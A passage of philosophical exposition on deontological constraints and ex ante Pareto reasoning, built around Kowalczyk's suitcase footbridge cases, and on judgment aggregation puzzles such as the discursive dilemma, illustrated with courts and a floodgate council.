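One response is to deny that an extra killing always makes things worse. Dougherty describes a ranking on which how bad a killing is depends on which other killings it prevents, though he does not think the ranking is correct. Anyone who responds this way has to answer Chappell's question of why preventing murders should matter so little.

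The more common solution, which Portmore also adopts, is to give each person a different ranking. But this brings back the contrast that consequentializers were supposed to remove, because the onlookers can rank the push first while the person on the bridge ranks it last.

Setiya avoids this by having everyone share one ranking. In *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) object that his theory misses some features of constraints. But they find it highly plausible that, in the cases he discusses, what a person must do matches what others should morally prefer her to do.

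Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentializing undermines the reason for doing it. Many consequentializers think killing one person to save five is wrong, but they remain consequentialists because they cannot see how it could ever be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Muñoz says this idea is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. But then two acts with the same effects cannot differ in themselves, and nothing makes killing worse than letting die.

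He illustrates this with a supervillain who can make people vanish just by willing it. In one case, five people will vanish unless the villain makes a sixth vanish, and he does. In the other, all six are going to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. The effects are the same, and the villain never moves his body in either case. Yet deontologists would say that he kills someone in the first case and only lets someone die in the second, because in the first case the sixth person was not in danger until the villain acted.

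Consequentializers also want to draw this distinction, but they cannot base it on what the villain produces. They have to admit that an act can also be a response to the situation, so a fact such as "he has a right not to be killed" can be a reason against it. Muñoz compares action to belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money may be a reason to get yourself hypnotized, but it has no bearing on whether the sum is correct. If action also partly involves responding properly to how things are, the best outcome need not settle what to do.

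Muñoz's argument does not affect some consequentializers. The encyclopedia describes one group who regard a deontological theory and its consequentialist counterpart as the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. They don't claim that consequentialism is especially compelling, so they don't have the motive his argument undermines. He is arguing against someone who hopes to keep both the constraint and the thought that only outcomes matter. She might say the push is bad because it violates the man's rights. Muñoz answers that if "violation" is just another word for the push, she has not explained why the push is bad. If she means that the man's rights should be respected for their own sake, she has accepted a reason against the push that does not come from its outcome.

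## Acts that are in everyone's expected interest

In Voting Footbridge, the man who would be pushed has every reason to vote against the push, and the onlookers who vote for it are giving up a life that isn't theirs. Approval is harder to dismiss when nobody knows who the victim will be, because everyone affected, including the person who will die, may then have good reason to agree.

### Three people in suitcases

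*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) describes a case called Opaque Footbridge. Three people, A, B and C, are each inside a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. A rescuer can push a lever that topples the suitcase on the bridge onto the track, where it will stop the trolley before it reaches the other two.

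If the rescuer does nothing, two of the three people die, so each has a 2/3 chance of death. If he pushes the lever, one dies, and each person's chance falls to 1/3. Transparent Footbridge is the same except that everyone knows who is in which suitcase. If A is on the bridge, pushing the lever raises A's risk of death from zero to 100%.

The argument for pushing in the opaque case relies on ex ante Pareto, the principle that one should choose an option if its prospects, given what is known beforehand, are best for everyone affected. Kowalczyk finds the principle attractive because violating it would be hard to justify to any of those people. He also assumes that being used to stop a trolley is no worse for the victim than being hit by one. Thomson disagreed about a similar comparison, as she thought it worse to have one's organs taken by force than to die of organ failure after a long illness.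 Even if being used is somewhat worse, pushing halves each person's risk of death, so it stops being in their interest only if dying as a trolley stop is at least twice as bad as dying on the track.

Deontologists have their own reason to make an exception here. Robert Nozick defended constraints by arguing that people lead separate lives, so someone harmed for the sake of others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". In Opaque Footbridge, everyone gets a better chance of living. Kowalczyk takes Nozick's remark to suggest that constraints do not apply in such cases.

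He sorts the possible views by what they imply about the two footbridges. The last two rows are compromises he attributes to Caspar Hare and Kieran Setiya.

| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare's view | Push | Either is permissible |
| Setiya's view | Either is permissible | Don't push |

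Permissivists reject constraints altogether, though they may allow people to do less than the best. Ex-ante deontologists accept constraints but set them aside when an act is in everyone's expected interest, while ex-post deontologists keep them even then.

### One person at a time

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that it is fine to act in a single individual's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals may add up to a dealing with a group. He thinks that if each individual dealing is fine, the dealing with the group should be too.

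Kowalczyk illustrates this with a second track beside the first. It has its own trolley and footbridge, but its three suitcases contain only sand. The rescuer has a button for each person. Button *a* moves A to the matching place on the second track and topples whatever is then on the second footbridge. If A was on the first footbridge, he is now on the second and falls to his death. If he was on the track, a suitcase of sand falls and saves him. Pressing the button cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to B or C. The other two buttons do the same for B and C, and pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

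*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) puts numbers on a similar argument by Johann Frick about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. For each child, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second is worth 9.99 in expectation, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose the second. About a thousand children will die, but whoever made the choice can tell each child that it was in that child's best interest.

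The step from one person to many is open to challenge. Suppose the rescuer knows that he will press all three buttons if he presses *a*, and none if he doesn't. His choice about *a* is then a choice about all three, so someone who objects to the lever can object to pressing *a* for the same reason. Kowalczyk concedes this and offers a different argument. If it is right to help one person without making anyone else worse off, the rescuer should press *a* rather than nothing, *a* and *b* rather than *a* alone, and all three rather than *a* and *b*. But an ex-post deontologist must prefer pressing nothing to pressing all three, so his choices form a cycle.

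Kowalczyk replaces the buttons with a timer to show that the circle does harm. If the rescuer stops the timer at 12:00 or never stops it, nobody moves to the second track. If he stops it at 12:30, all three move; at 13:00, only A and B move; and at 13:30, only A moves. Stopping it at 12:00 also leaves the survivor mildly traumatized.

At 13:30 the rescuer should stop the timer, because that would help A and affect nobody else. At 13:00 he can foresee this, so he should stop it then and help B as well, and at 12:30 he should stop it to help C too. So at noon, letting the timer run amounts to pushing the lever. An ex-post deontologist has to stop it at once, so two people die and the survivor is traumatized. The same two would have died if he had never touched the timer, but nobody would have been traumatized.

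He could escape by refusing to help one of the three at the relevant moment. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism". Someone who won't push A off a bridge to save others can say he cares about A, but this is a poor excuse for denying A a better chance of survival when nobody else is affected.

### Finding out who is on the bridge

Ex-ante deontologists avoid this trouble because they push the lever in the opaque case. They run into difficulty when the rescuer learns who is in which suitcase while there is still time to stop.

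Kowalczyk's Case One begins at noon. Everyone will have peeked out of their suitcases by 13:00, and the trolley will arrive at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so it works only if the rescuer starts pushing at noon and keeps pushing until the trolley comes. If he stops at 13:00, the person on the bridge will realize how close he came to a terrible death and will be mildly traumatized. The rescuer can also walk away at noon.

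At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so an ex-ante deontologist starts to push. At 13:00 he sees who is on the bridge, say A. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so the constraint applies again and he has to stop. The two people on the track die, as they would have if he had walked away, and A is traumatized for nothing, all of which he could have predicted at noon.

Kowalczyk thinks it is irrational to begin something knowing that one will abandon it, and wrong to let somebody suffer for it. He supports the moral claim with a principle called Sequential Pareto, under which a person may not follow a course of action if another available one is certain to turn out the same except that someone is better off. Hare's and Setiya's views have the same problem, because both permit the rescuer to start at noon and stop at 13:00.

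The obvious reply is that the rescuer should think ahead. In what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, a person predicts what he will do later and treats that as fixed when he decides what to do now. In Case One, the rescuer knows he would stop at 13:00. He therefore walks away at noon, because starting to push would leave everyone with the same 2/3 chance of death and add a chance of trauma.

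Kowalczyk answers with Case Two, in which the lever now works smoothly and the rescuer has to stay until 13:00. He can topple the suitcase at noon, or wait until everyone knows who is where and decide then. If he topples it at noon, the two survivors will be mildly traumatized by an extra hour of screaming from the person who fell. A sophisticated ex-ante deontologist knows that he would refuse to topple it at 13:00, so waiting would give each person a 2/3 chance of death. He therefore topples it at noon, which gives each person a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of mild trauma.

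| Case | Plan | Who dies | Who is traumatized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Walk away at noon | The two on the track | Nobody |
| One | Push at noon, stop at 13:00 | The two on the track | The person on the bridge |
| Two | Push at noon | The person on the bridge | The two survivors |
| Two | Wait, then push at 13:00 | The person on the bridge | Nobody |
| Two | Wait, then don't push | The two on the track | Nobody |

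In Case Two the rescuer makes two people suffer so that he can act before he finds out whom he is killing. If he waited and then pushed, the same person would die and the survivors would be spared the screaming.

A deontologist might deny that those two plans turn out the same in every other way. At 13:00 the person on the bridge knows where he is and can beg the rescuer to stop, so pushing him then means killing him over his protest, whereas at noon he hasn't protested. This reply doesn't help in Case One, where nobody is pushed under either plan. It also fails if the people in the suitcases are unconscious and only the rescuer learns who they are, because the rescuer would then be avoiding a fact that changes nothing for the victim.

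Another way out is to choose a plan and stick to it. According to Kowalczyk, Thomson held a view like this in 1990. She allowed a killing if it had once been to everyone's advantage that one of them die later, and the only change since then was that it had become clear who it would be. On this view, the rescuer in Case Two can wait until 13:00 and then push, which avoids the trauma.

But the view makes the distant past matter in a strange way. Suppose that in 1990 the rescuer foresaw that he would face Transparent Footbridge in 2020. Whether he may push in 2020 would depend on whether he had also foreseen who would be in which suitcase. The view also undermines confidence in the ordinary verdict on the footbridge, since there may well have been an earlier time when the push was in everyone's interest.

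Kowalczyk concludes that deontologists should give up constraints. Case One does seem to be a serious problem for anyone who thinks a constraint stops applying under ignorance and applies again with knowledge. But his argument also depends on the claim that pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge is in everyone's interest, which some philosophers doubt.

### Whose prospects improve?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify her. Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, who have the same acute illness, and she has only one dose of the cure. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will come later, but Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice. A full dose would give a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. Penelope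 can give the whole dose to the first arrival or split it.

| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients by their first names, giving away the whole dose is better for both, but if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, it is much worse for one of them. Yet both pairs of names refer to the same two patients.

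The suitcases have the same structure. Pushing the lever improves the prospects of A, B and C. But the rescuer can also identify the same three people by position, as the person on the bridge, the person in the nearer suitcase on the track and the person in the farther one. Under this description, the person on the bridge is perfectly safe unless the rescuer kills him.

Mahtani considers two ways to repair the ex ante Pareto principle. An option could count as better for everyone if it is better under at least one way of identifying all the people affected, or only if it is better under every way of identifying them. She argues that the first version turns the principle into a form of utilitarianism, and she prefers the second. Under the second version, the principle would no longer require pushing the lever, because doing so isn't better under every way of identifying the people. We also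 can't just stipulate that first names are the right way to identify people, because that would itself be a moral choice.

Kowalczyk is not much troubled by this puzzle, which he expects to have the same kind of solution as a familiar one in the logic of knowledge. He also points out that the principle could use objective chances instead of what the rescuer knows. That would help if a truly random machine were going to shuffle the suitcases after the rescuer had committed himself, but in Opaque Footbridge they have already been shuffled. In a thesis on the separateness of persons, Steuwer defends a moral theory that discounts people's complaints only for objective risk. On such a theory, the person already on the bridge could presumably complain of certain death, even though he doesn't know that he is the one with the complaint.

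Rüger illustrates this complaint with a case. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and he orders you to choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass. The heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, and the fragments will permanently disfigure the 25, reducing each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, Rüger thinks you should save her. He also thinks it can't matter if the boxes turn opaque and you no longer know whose life is at stake.

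But it does matter if you judge by prospects. With opaque boxes, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante Pareto therefore favors the killing. Rüger's case won't persuade a utilitarian, who would let Zeta die even if the boxes were transparent, because total well-being is higher that way. It is more of a problem for people who want to protect Zeta when they can see her but are willing to sacrifice her when they can't.

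### Interest and agreement

Setiya holds that the rescuer may push the lever in the opaque case but doesn't have to (see the table above). In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020), he argues that not knowing who will die affects the ethics of killing. As Kowalczyk reports his view, the rescuer has to weigh each person's interest in surviving against the value of that person's autonomy, and neither clearly outweighs the other. Pushing the lever is a kind of paternalism, because the rescuer gambles with three people's lives for their own good without asking them.

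Kowalczyk replies that the case would be no different if the suitcases contained children too young to have any autonomy. That may be right about children, but adults usually have a say in such things. So Hare's starting point, that it is fine to act in an individual's expected interests, holds only if the person has agreed or is unable to answer.

If the people in the suitcases can't answer, the rescuer might rely on presumed consent, as surgeons do with unconscious patients. But an emergency operation is meant to help the patient. If C is on the bridge, toppling the suitcase kills him without benefiting him. The rescuer can say that he acted in C's interest only because he didn't know where C was. And C would have had good reason to agree, but as with any hypothetical consent, that doesn't mean he did.

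Suppose instead that the suitcases have intercoms and the rescuer asks. A and C say yes. B says no, because she would rather take her chances than live because someone was thrown in front of a trolley. Pushing may still be in her interest. *What is a Right?* (Setiya 2025) explains rights in terms of the reasons that consent supplies. If you have a right that someone do something, his lack of consent is no reason against making him do it. The rescuer has no right to use B to stop the trolley, so her refusal is still a reason against pushing.

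Kowalczyk could try to treat respect for B's refusal as one of her interests, as he does for a committed Jehovah's Witness who needs a risky but life-saving blood transfusion. If overriding the patient's wishes is a serious enough harm, the transfusion isn't better for the patient, so ex ante Pareto doesn't recommend it. If the harm is slight, Kowalczyk thinks the doctor should go ahead. But once interests include having one's wishes respected, the rescuer can't tell from the odds of survival alone whether pushing is in everyone's interest, because he also has to know what they want.

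If all three say yes, the rescuer is in a much stronger position, because each has agreed to this particular act knowing that they may be the one it kills. The person on the bridge has therefore waived his own claim against being toppled, which the onlookers in Voting Footbridge could not do for him. A two-to-one vote would not be enough, because each person can waive only their own claim, and there would be a 1/3 chance that the rescuer kills the one who refused.

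Even unanimous agreement may not last. Suppose that A, B and C all agree at noon in Case One, and that A finds himself on the bridge at 13:00 and shouts for the rescuer to stop. If the agreement is like consent to surgery, which a patient can usually withdraw until the operation begins, the rescuer must stop, and Case One turns out as badly as before. If it is like a bet, which a gambler can't take back once the wheel has stopped, the rescuer may topple A while he pleads for his life. The agreement is strongest if the rescuer can finish the act before anyone learns where they are.

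### A duel at dawn

Two people can also agree to a risk because each thinks the other will probably suffer the harm. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each also thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so both expect to gain from fighting.

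If each duelist estimates their chance of winning at exactly 85%, each expects the duel to be worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. That is slightly better than no duel, so they both want to fight. But they can't both be right, because their estimates add up to 170% and only one can win. If they agreed that each had an even chance, the duel would be worth −2 to each. No shared estimate would make both want to fight, since each needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning to think it worthwhile.

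*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) introduced the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they value. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as they agree. Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build, because one group wants the bridge for an effect that the other would count against it.

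The people in the suitcases don't have this problem. Each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of being on the track, and those chances add up to two, the number of people actually on it. They also all approve for the same reason, which is that pushing the lever makes them more likely to live.

Suppose the three people are overconfident, each 90% sure of being on the track because of a lucky feeling. Their unanimity would still count under the test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), which requires only that some shared beliefs could lead everyone to the same preference. The true odds would do so here, but no shared beliefs could for the duellists. The 2004 paper has a stricter test, which applies only to options whose odds everyone actually agrees on, so the agreement of the three wouldn't pass it.

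Gilboa and colleagues say that the duel might still be all right. They object to a third party citing the duellists' agreement as proof that the duel is good. That leaves open whether each man has permitted the other to shoot at him, and he may well have, even though the two want opposite results. In that case they have authorized an act without endorsing a common outcome, which is the reverse of what the onlookers at the footbridge do.

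Mongin makes a related point about elections. Everyone may vote for the same candidate for strategic reasons, even though some would have preferred someone else. She is still the legitimate winner, but her victory doesn't show that everyone prefers her.

Agreement can mislead even when people reason perfectly and want the same thing. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back. 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and neither person sees what the other drew. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, counting zero as even. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so both answer "odd". The observer should conclude that the total is even, because only someone who drew a white ball would answer "odd".

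*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of agreement, in which people agree only because each has different private information, "complementary ignorance". The test in the 2004 paper doesn't screen it out, because the two people assign the same probability. In Mongin's example, their original agreement disappears if they hear each other's answers. Each can then work out that the other also drew a white ball, and both change their answer to "even".

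## How votes on separate questions can approve an act everyone rejects

The two people who drew balls from the urn had to answer only one question, but a group deciding whether to act usually faces several connected ones. Premise 2 of the argument for the push, that a group endorses an outcome if its members do, is hard to deny when the outcome is the only question. But the argument's conclusion is about an act, so the group also needs a view on whether the act is necessary and whether it is permissible. If the group settles each question by majority vote, the results can together approve an act that no member approves.

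### Three judges and a contract

Two legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, noticed this problem in courts in the 1980s. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell their best-known example. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
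| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers are not. Most of the judges think there was a contract, most think there was a breach, and most think the defendant isn't liable. This can happen because the majorities consist of different judges. Judges 1 and 3 think there was a contract, Judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, and only Judge 3 thinks there was both.

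Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that bases its decisions on reasons can run into it, with or without a legal doctrine. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces versions of the idea to work by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952, before either name was in use.

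The court can avoid contradicting itself in two ways. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable. Voting Footbridge is conclusion-based, because the onlookers vote on the push itself and the robot never asks for their reasons.

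### Three councillors and a floodgate

With three premises, a group can approve an act that every member rejects. Suppose a river is rising above a town. A council of three can open a gate that would send the water across a farm, but the farm's owner has refused permission. The councillors agree that they should open the gate if and only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Outcome: would it be better for the farm to flood than for the town to flood?
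- Necessity: will the town flood unless the gate opens?
- Permissibility: if nothing else will prevent a worse flood, may the council flood the farm without the owner's consent?

Ruth thinks the town would suffer only wet cellars, while the farm would lose a house and a herd. Sam expects the sandbags to hold. Vera thinks nobody may flood the farm against the owner's will.

| | Outcome | Necessity | Permissibility | Open the gate? |
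|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sam | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vera | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

A clerk who applied the premise-based procedure would open the gate, although all three councillors oppose it. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among employees who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but every employee votes against the plan.

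Only two of the three councillors endorse the outcome here, whereas the argument for the push starts from the premise that everyone does. We can remove that difference by adding a fourth question, whether the council has the legal power to open the gate. Suppose Ruth now endorses the outcome but thinks only the regional authority has that power, while Sam and Vera think the council has it. The council then endorses the outcome unanimously and accepts each of the other three claims by 2–1, yet none of the councillors would permit the act.

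The example extends to any number of premises. Suppose there are *k* premises, and the group divides into *k* equal parts that each reject a different one. Then 1 − 1/*k* of the group supports each premise, but nobody accepts the conclusion.

| Number of premises | Support for each premise | Support for the act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% |

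Even if 90% of the public accept each of the ten findings in an official report, it is possible that nobody accepts the recommendation that follows from them.

With ten premises, 90% is the highest support every premise can have without someone accepting the act. If more than 90% accept each premise, fewer than 10% reject each one. The people who reject at least one premise then make up less than the whole group, so at least one person accepts all ten. For the same reason, two premises are too few for majority votes to approve an act everyone rejects. If a majority accepts each premise, at least one person accepts both, as in the contract case.

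Grandi uses this overlap to prove a general result about groups with an odd number of members. When every member's answers satisfy a consistency rule, the majority's answers are guaranteed to satisfy it too if and only if the rule can be written as a set of constraints that each involve at most two questions. One such constraint is "Anyone who endorses the outcome must approve the act." If most members endorsed the outcome and most rejected the act, at least one member would have done both and broken the rule.

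Premise 3 has this safe form. If all the councillors accepted it and voted accordingly, the council could never endorse the outcome and reject the act. But they don't accept it, because they think a good outcome justifies opening the gate only if doing so is also necessary and permissible. That rule involves too many questions for majority voting to preserve.

### Why another voting rule does not help

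It would be natural to blame majority rule and look for something better. List and Pettit proved that no replacement can meet a short list of conditions. Their theorem applies when a group has to judge at least two separate claims and also whether both are true. It concerns yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence. The conditions are:

- The rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member is consistent and answers every question (universal domain).
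- It makes no difference which member holds which opinions (anonymity).
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question (systematicity).
- The group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The contract case shows why a court of three can't satisfy them all. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that there was not both a contract and a breach. Because each claim has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to hold that there was both a contract and a breach, because it has rejected the claim that there was not, yet it hasn't accepted that there was either one. List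 and Pettit prove the same for groups of other sizes, and Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls their theorem the first of a long list.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. It can abandon anonymity and let the chair decide. It can also rely on its members not to disagree in every possible way. Suppose they can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority every time, so the majority's answers are as consistent as hers. (Whether discussion brings people into such a line is a separate question.)

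A group can also leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit cite a theorem that a group will not contradict itself if it accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, where *k* is the number of questions on the ballot, including the conclusion. The original council had four questions, so a claim would need the support of more than 75% of members. None of the three premises would pass, and the council could reject the act without contradicting itself.

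List and Pettit warn that a group with such a demanding rule would often be unable to act. That may seem acceptable if the alternative is to flood a farm against its owner's will, but if the sandbags fail, the people in the town will suffer because the council couldn't decide.

### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because the members' votes settle the premises but not the conclusion. Pettit thinks groups should use it, or something similar, whenever they can agree on what the premises are.

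Pettit's main reason is that people under a group's power can challenge its decisions effectively only if they can learn the reasons for them and hold the group to those reasons. It is pointless to argue with a court that finds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but still rules for the defendant. Pettit calls a group that stands by its reasons "conversable", as a person is.

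He also points out that the result of a vote on the conclusion depends partly on how much the majorities for the different premises overlap, which has nothing to do with whether the premises are true. Voting only on the conclusion makes it easier for members to hide a prejudice, or to stop thinking once they find one premise they reject.

If the council had to vote on whether it may flood land without consent, the farm's owner could find out that it believes it may, and contest that view. But under the same procedure, the council would flood her farm even when every councillor thinks it should stay dry. Pettit acknowledges that a group that decides by voting on premises can adopt a course that most of its members reject.

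Pettit replies to a similar objection based on another of Kornhauser and Sager's cases. A prisoner should get a retrial if the first court heard inadmissible evidence or if the prisoner's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the complaint about the evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Both complaints fail by 2–1, although two of the three judges would order a retrial. Pettit agrees it is plausible that the prisoner should get one. He says the judges can treat the implausible result as a sign that they should revise one of their votes on the complaints. Or they can require a unanimous vote to dismiss a complaint, since the mistake they most want to avoid is denying a retrial to someone who deserves it.

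The same reasoning would keep the floodgate closed. If the worst mistake is to flood a farm wrongly, the council should act only on premises that all its members accept, and there are none. But Pettit's reply somewhat weakens his view, because it lets people's opinion of the conclusion affect how they count the votes on the reasons. It also helps only if somebody checks the conclusion with the members before acting on it. If the councillors try to revise a premise instead, they will find that each of them thinks one of the three is false, but they disagree about which.

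The premise-based procedure can also block an act that everyone supports. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature considering whether to protect a natural habitat. One third of the members want to protect it for science, another third for religious reasons and the rest to attract tourists. Each reason fails by two to one, so a premise-based legislature would leave the habitat unprotected. People who think groups should agree on actions and keep their reasons private can point to cases like this.

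If the premises are matters of fact, it is also possible to ask which procedure is more often right. Pettit calculates that if three people each have a two-thirds chance of being right about a question, their majority has a 74% chance. Suppose the councillors are this reliable about each of their three premises and make their mistakes independently. (This treats permissibility as something they can be right or wrong about.) The chances that the council opens the gate are then:

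| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true, so it should open the gate | 41% | 21% |
| One premise is false, so it should not | 14% | 6% |

The premise-based council is more likely to open the gate both when it should and when it shouldn't. If most members accept all the premises, then each premise has majority support. So when an act requires all the premises to be true, the premise-based procedure approves every act that a direct vote would approve, and sometimes others. A group that fears wrongful action more than wrongful inaction therefore has a reason to vote on the act directly.

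In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) reaches similar results for two premises, partly by extending work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose members are right about each premise between 50% and 71% of the time. If both premises are true, a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly get it wrong, while one that votes on the premises will almost certainly get it right. If either premise is false, voting on the conclusion is at least as reliable, though the group may be right for the wrong reasons.

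A conclusion that nobody accepts can authorize someone to act in one kind of case, where the people involved have agreed to the procedure that produced it. A judge who voted against liability may still sign the judgment, because she has agreed to be bound by the court's way of reaching verdicts. A club could likewise adopt the premise-based procedure for spending its own money. Its treasurer could then make a payment that every member would have voted down, because the members authorized the procedure and the money is theirs.

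The clerk at the floodgate can't say the same unless the councillors agreed beforehand that their votes on the premises would decide the matter. If he combined three separate votes without such an agreement, he chose the procedure himself. (Who is to blame for the flood is a separate question.) Even if the councillors agreed to the procedure, they could waive only their own objections, not the farmer's.

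### How often the votes conflict

If opinions are random, separate votes rarely approve an act that everyone rejects. Suppose three people answer the council's three questions by tossing coins. There are 512 possible sets of answers. In six of them, or about 1%, every premise passes and all three people reject the act. In another 36, or 7%, every premise passes and two of the three reject it. Unanimous rejection is even less likely in larger groups, because one person who accepts every premise prevents it.

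Conflicts between the premises and a mere majority can be much more common. List calculated how likely they are for two premises. The results depend on the size of the group and on how many people accept both premises, only one of them, or neither:

| Group size | 25% both, 25% only the first, 25% only the second, 25% neither | 30% both, 25% only the first, 25% only the second, 20% neither | 55% both, 20% only the first, 20% only the second, 5% neither |
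|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 51 | 25% | 58% | 24% |
| 1,001 | 25% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

The percentages at the top of each column are the chances that any one member holds those views. In the middle column, each member has a 55% chance of accepting each premise but only a 30% chance of accepting both. A large group will therefore almost certainly accept each premise and reject the conclusion. In the last column, most members accept both premises, so a large group will almost certainly accept the conclusion too.

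If people's answers to different questions are independent, a conflict is nearly certain in a large group when each premise has more than 50% support but less than a limit that rises with the number of premises. List puts the limit at 71% for two premises, 79% for three and 84% for four, and the same formula gives 93% for ten. Ten findings with 90% support each would therefore normally lead to a recommendation that most people reject, because only about 35% would accept all ten.

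In practice, people's answers to separate questions are often not independent. Someone who wants the gate open may be quicker to believe that the sandbags will fail and that the farmer has no right to object. If the same people say yes to every question, the separate votes no longer conflict with what people think of the act itself.

List says these calculations don't prove that conflicts are common in practice. But he shows that if every possible set of answers is equally likely, conflicts are more likely than the most famous voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As a group grows, the chance of a conflict over two premises approaches 25%, while the chance of that paradox approaches about 9%.

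### Packages that nobody voted for

Separate votes can produce a result that nobody chose even when the questions have no logical connection. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour 1998) describes referendums in which the winning combination of answers gets fewer votes than any other. The table adapts its 13-voter example to a town with two farms upstream. The three proposals are to compensate farmers for flood damage, to build a gate that would flood the north farm, and to build another that would flood the south farm.

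| Compensation | North gate | South gate | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Each gate wins by 7 votes to 6, and compensation loses by 7 to 6, so the town will flood both farms and pay neither farmer. Nobody voted for that combination, because only three people voted for both gates and all three also voted for compensation.

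The result may still be a reasonable compromise. Brams and colleagues prove that voting on each question separately always selects the package that matches the most individual answers in total. Nine of the 13 voters got the result they voted for on two of the three proposals, and they have little reason to object if they care about each proposal separately. But the three who supported both gates may have done so only because they expected the farmers to be paid, and they could not express that condition on the ballot.

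Unlike the court's and the council's answers, the town's don't contradict one another. But if everyone agreed that the town must not flood both farms without compensation, the result would break that rule even though every voter's ballot follows it. For this reason, Grandi treats such elections and the discursive dilemma as instances of the same problem. The rule connects three questions, which is enough for majority voting to break it.

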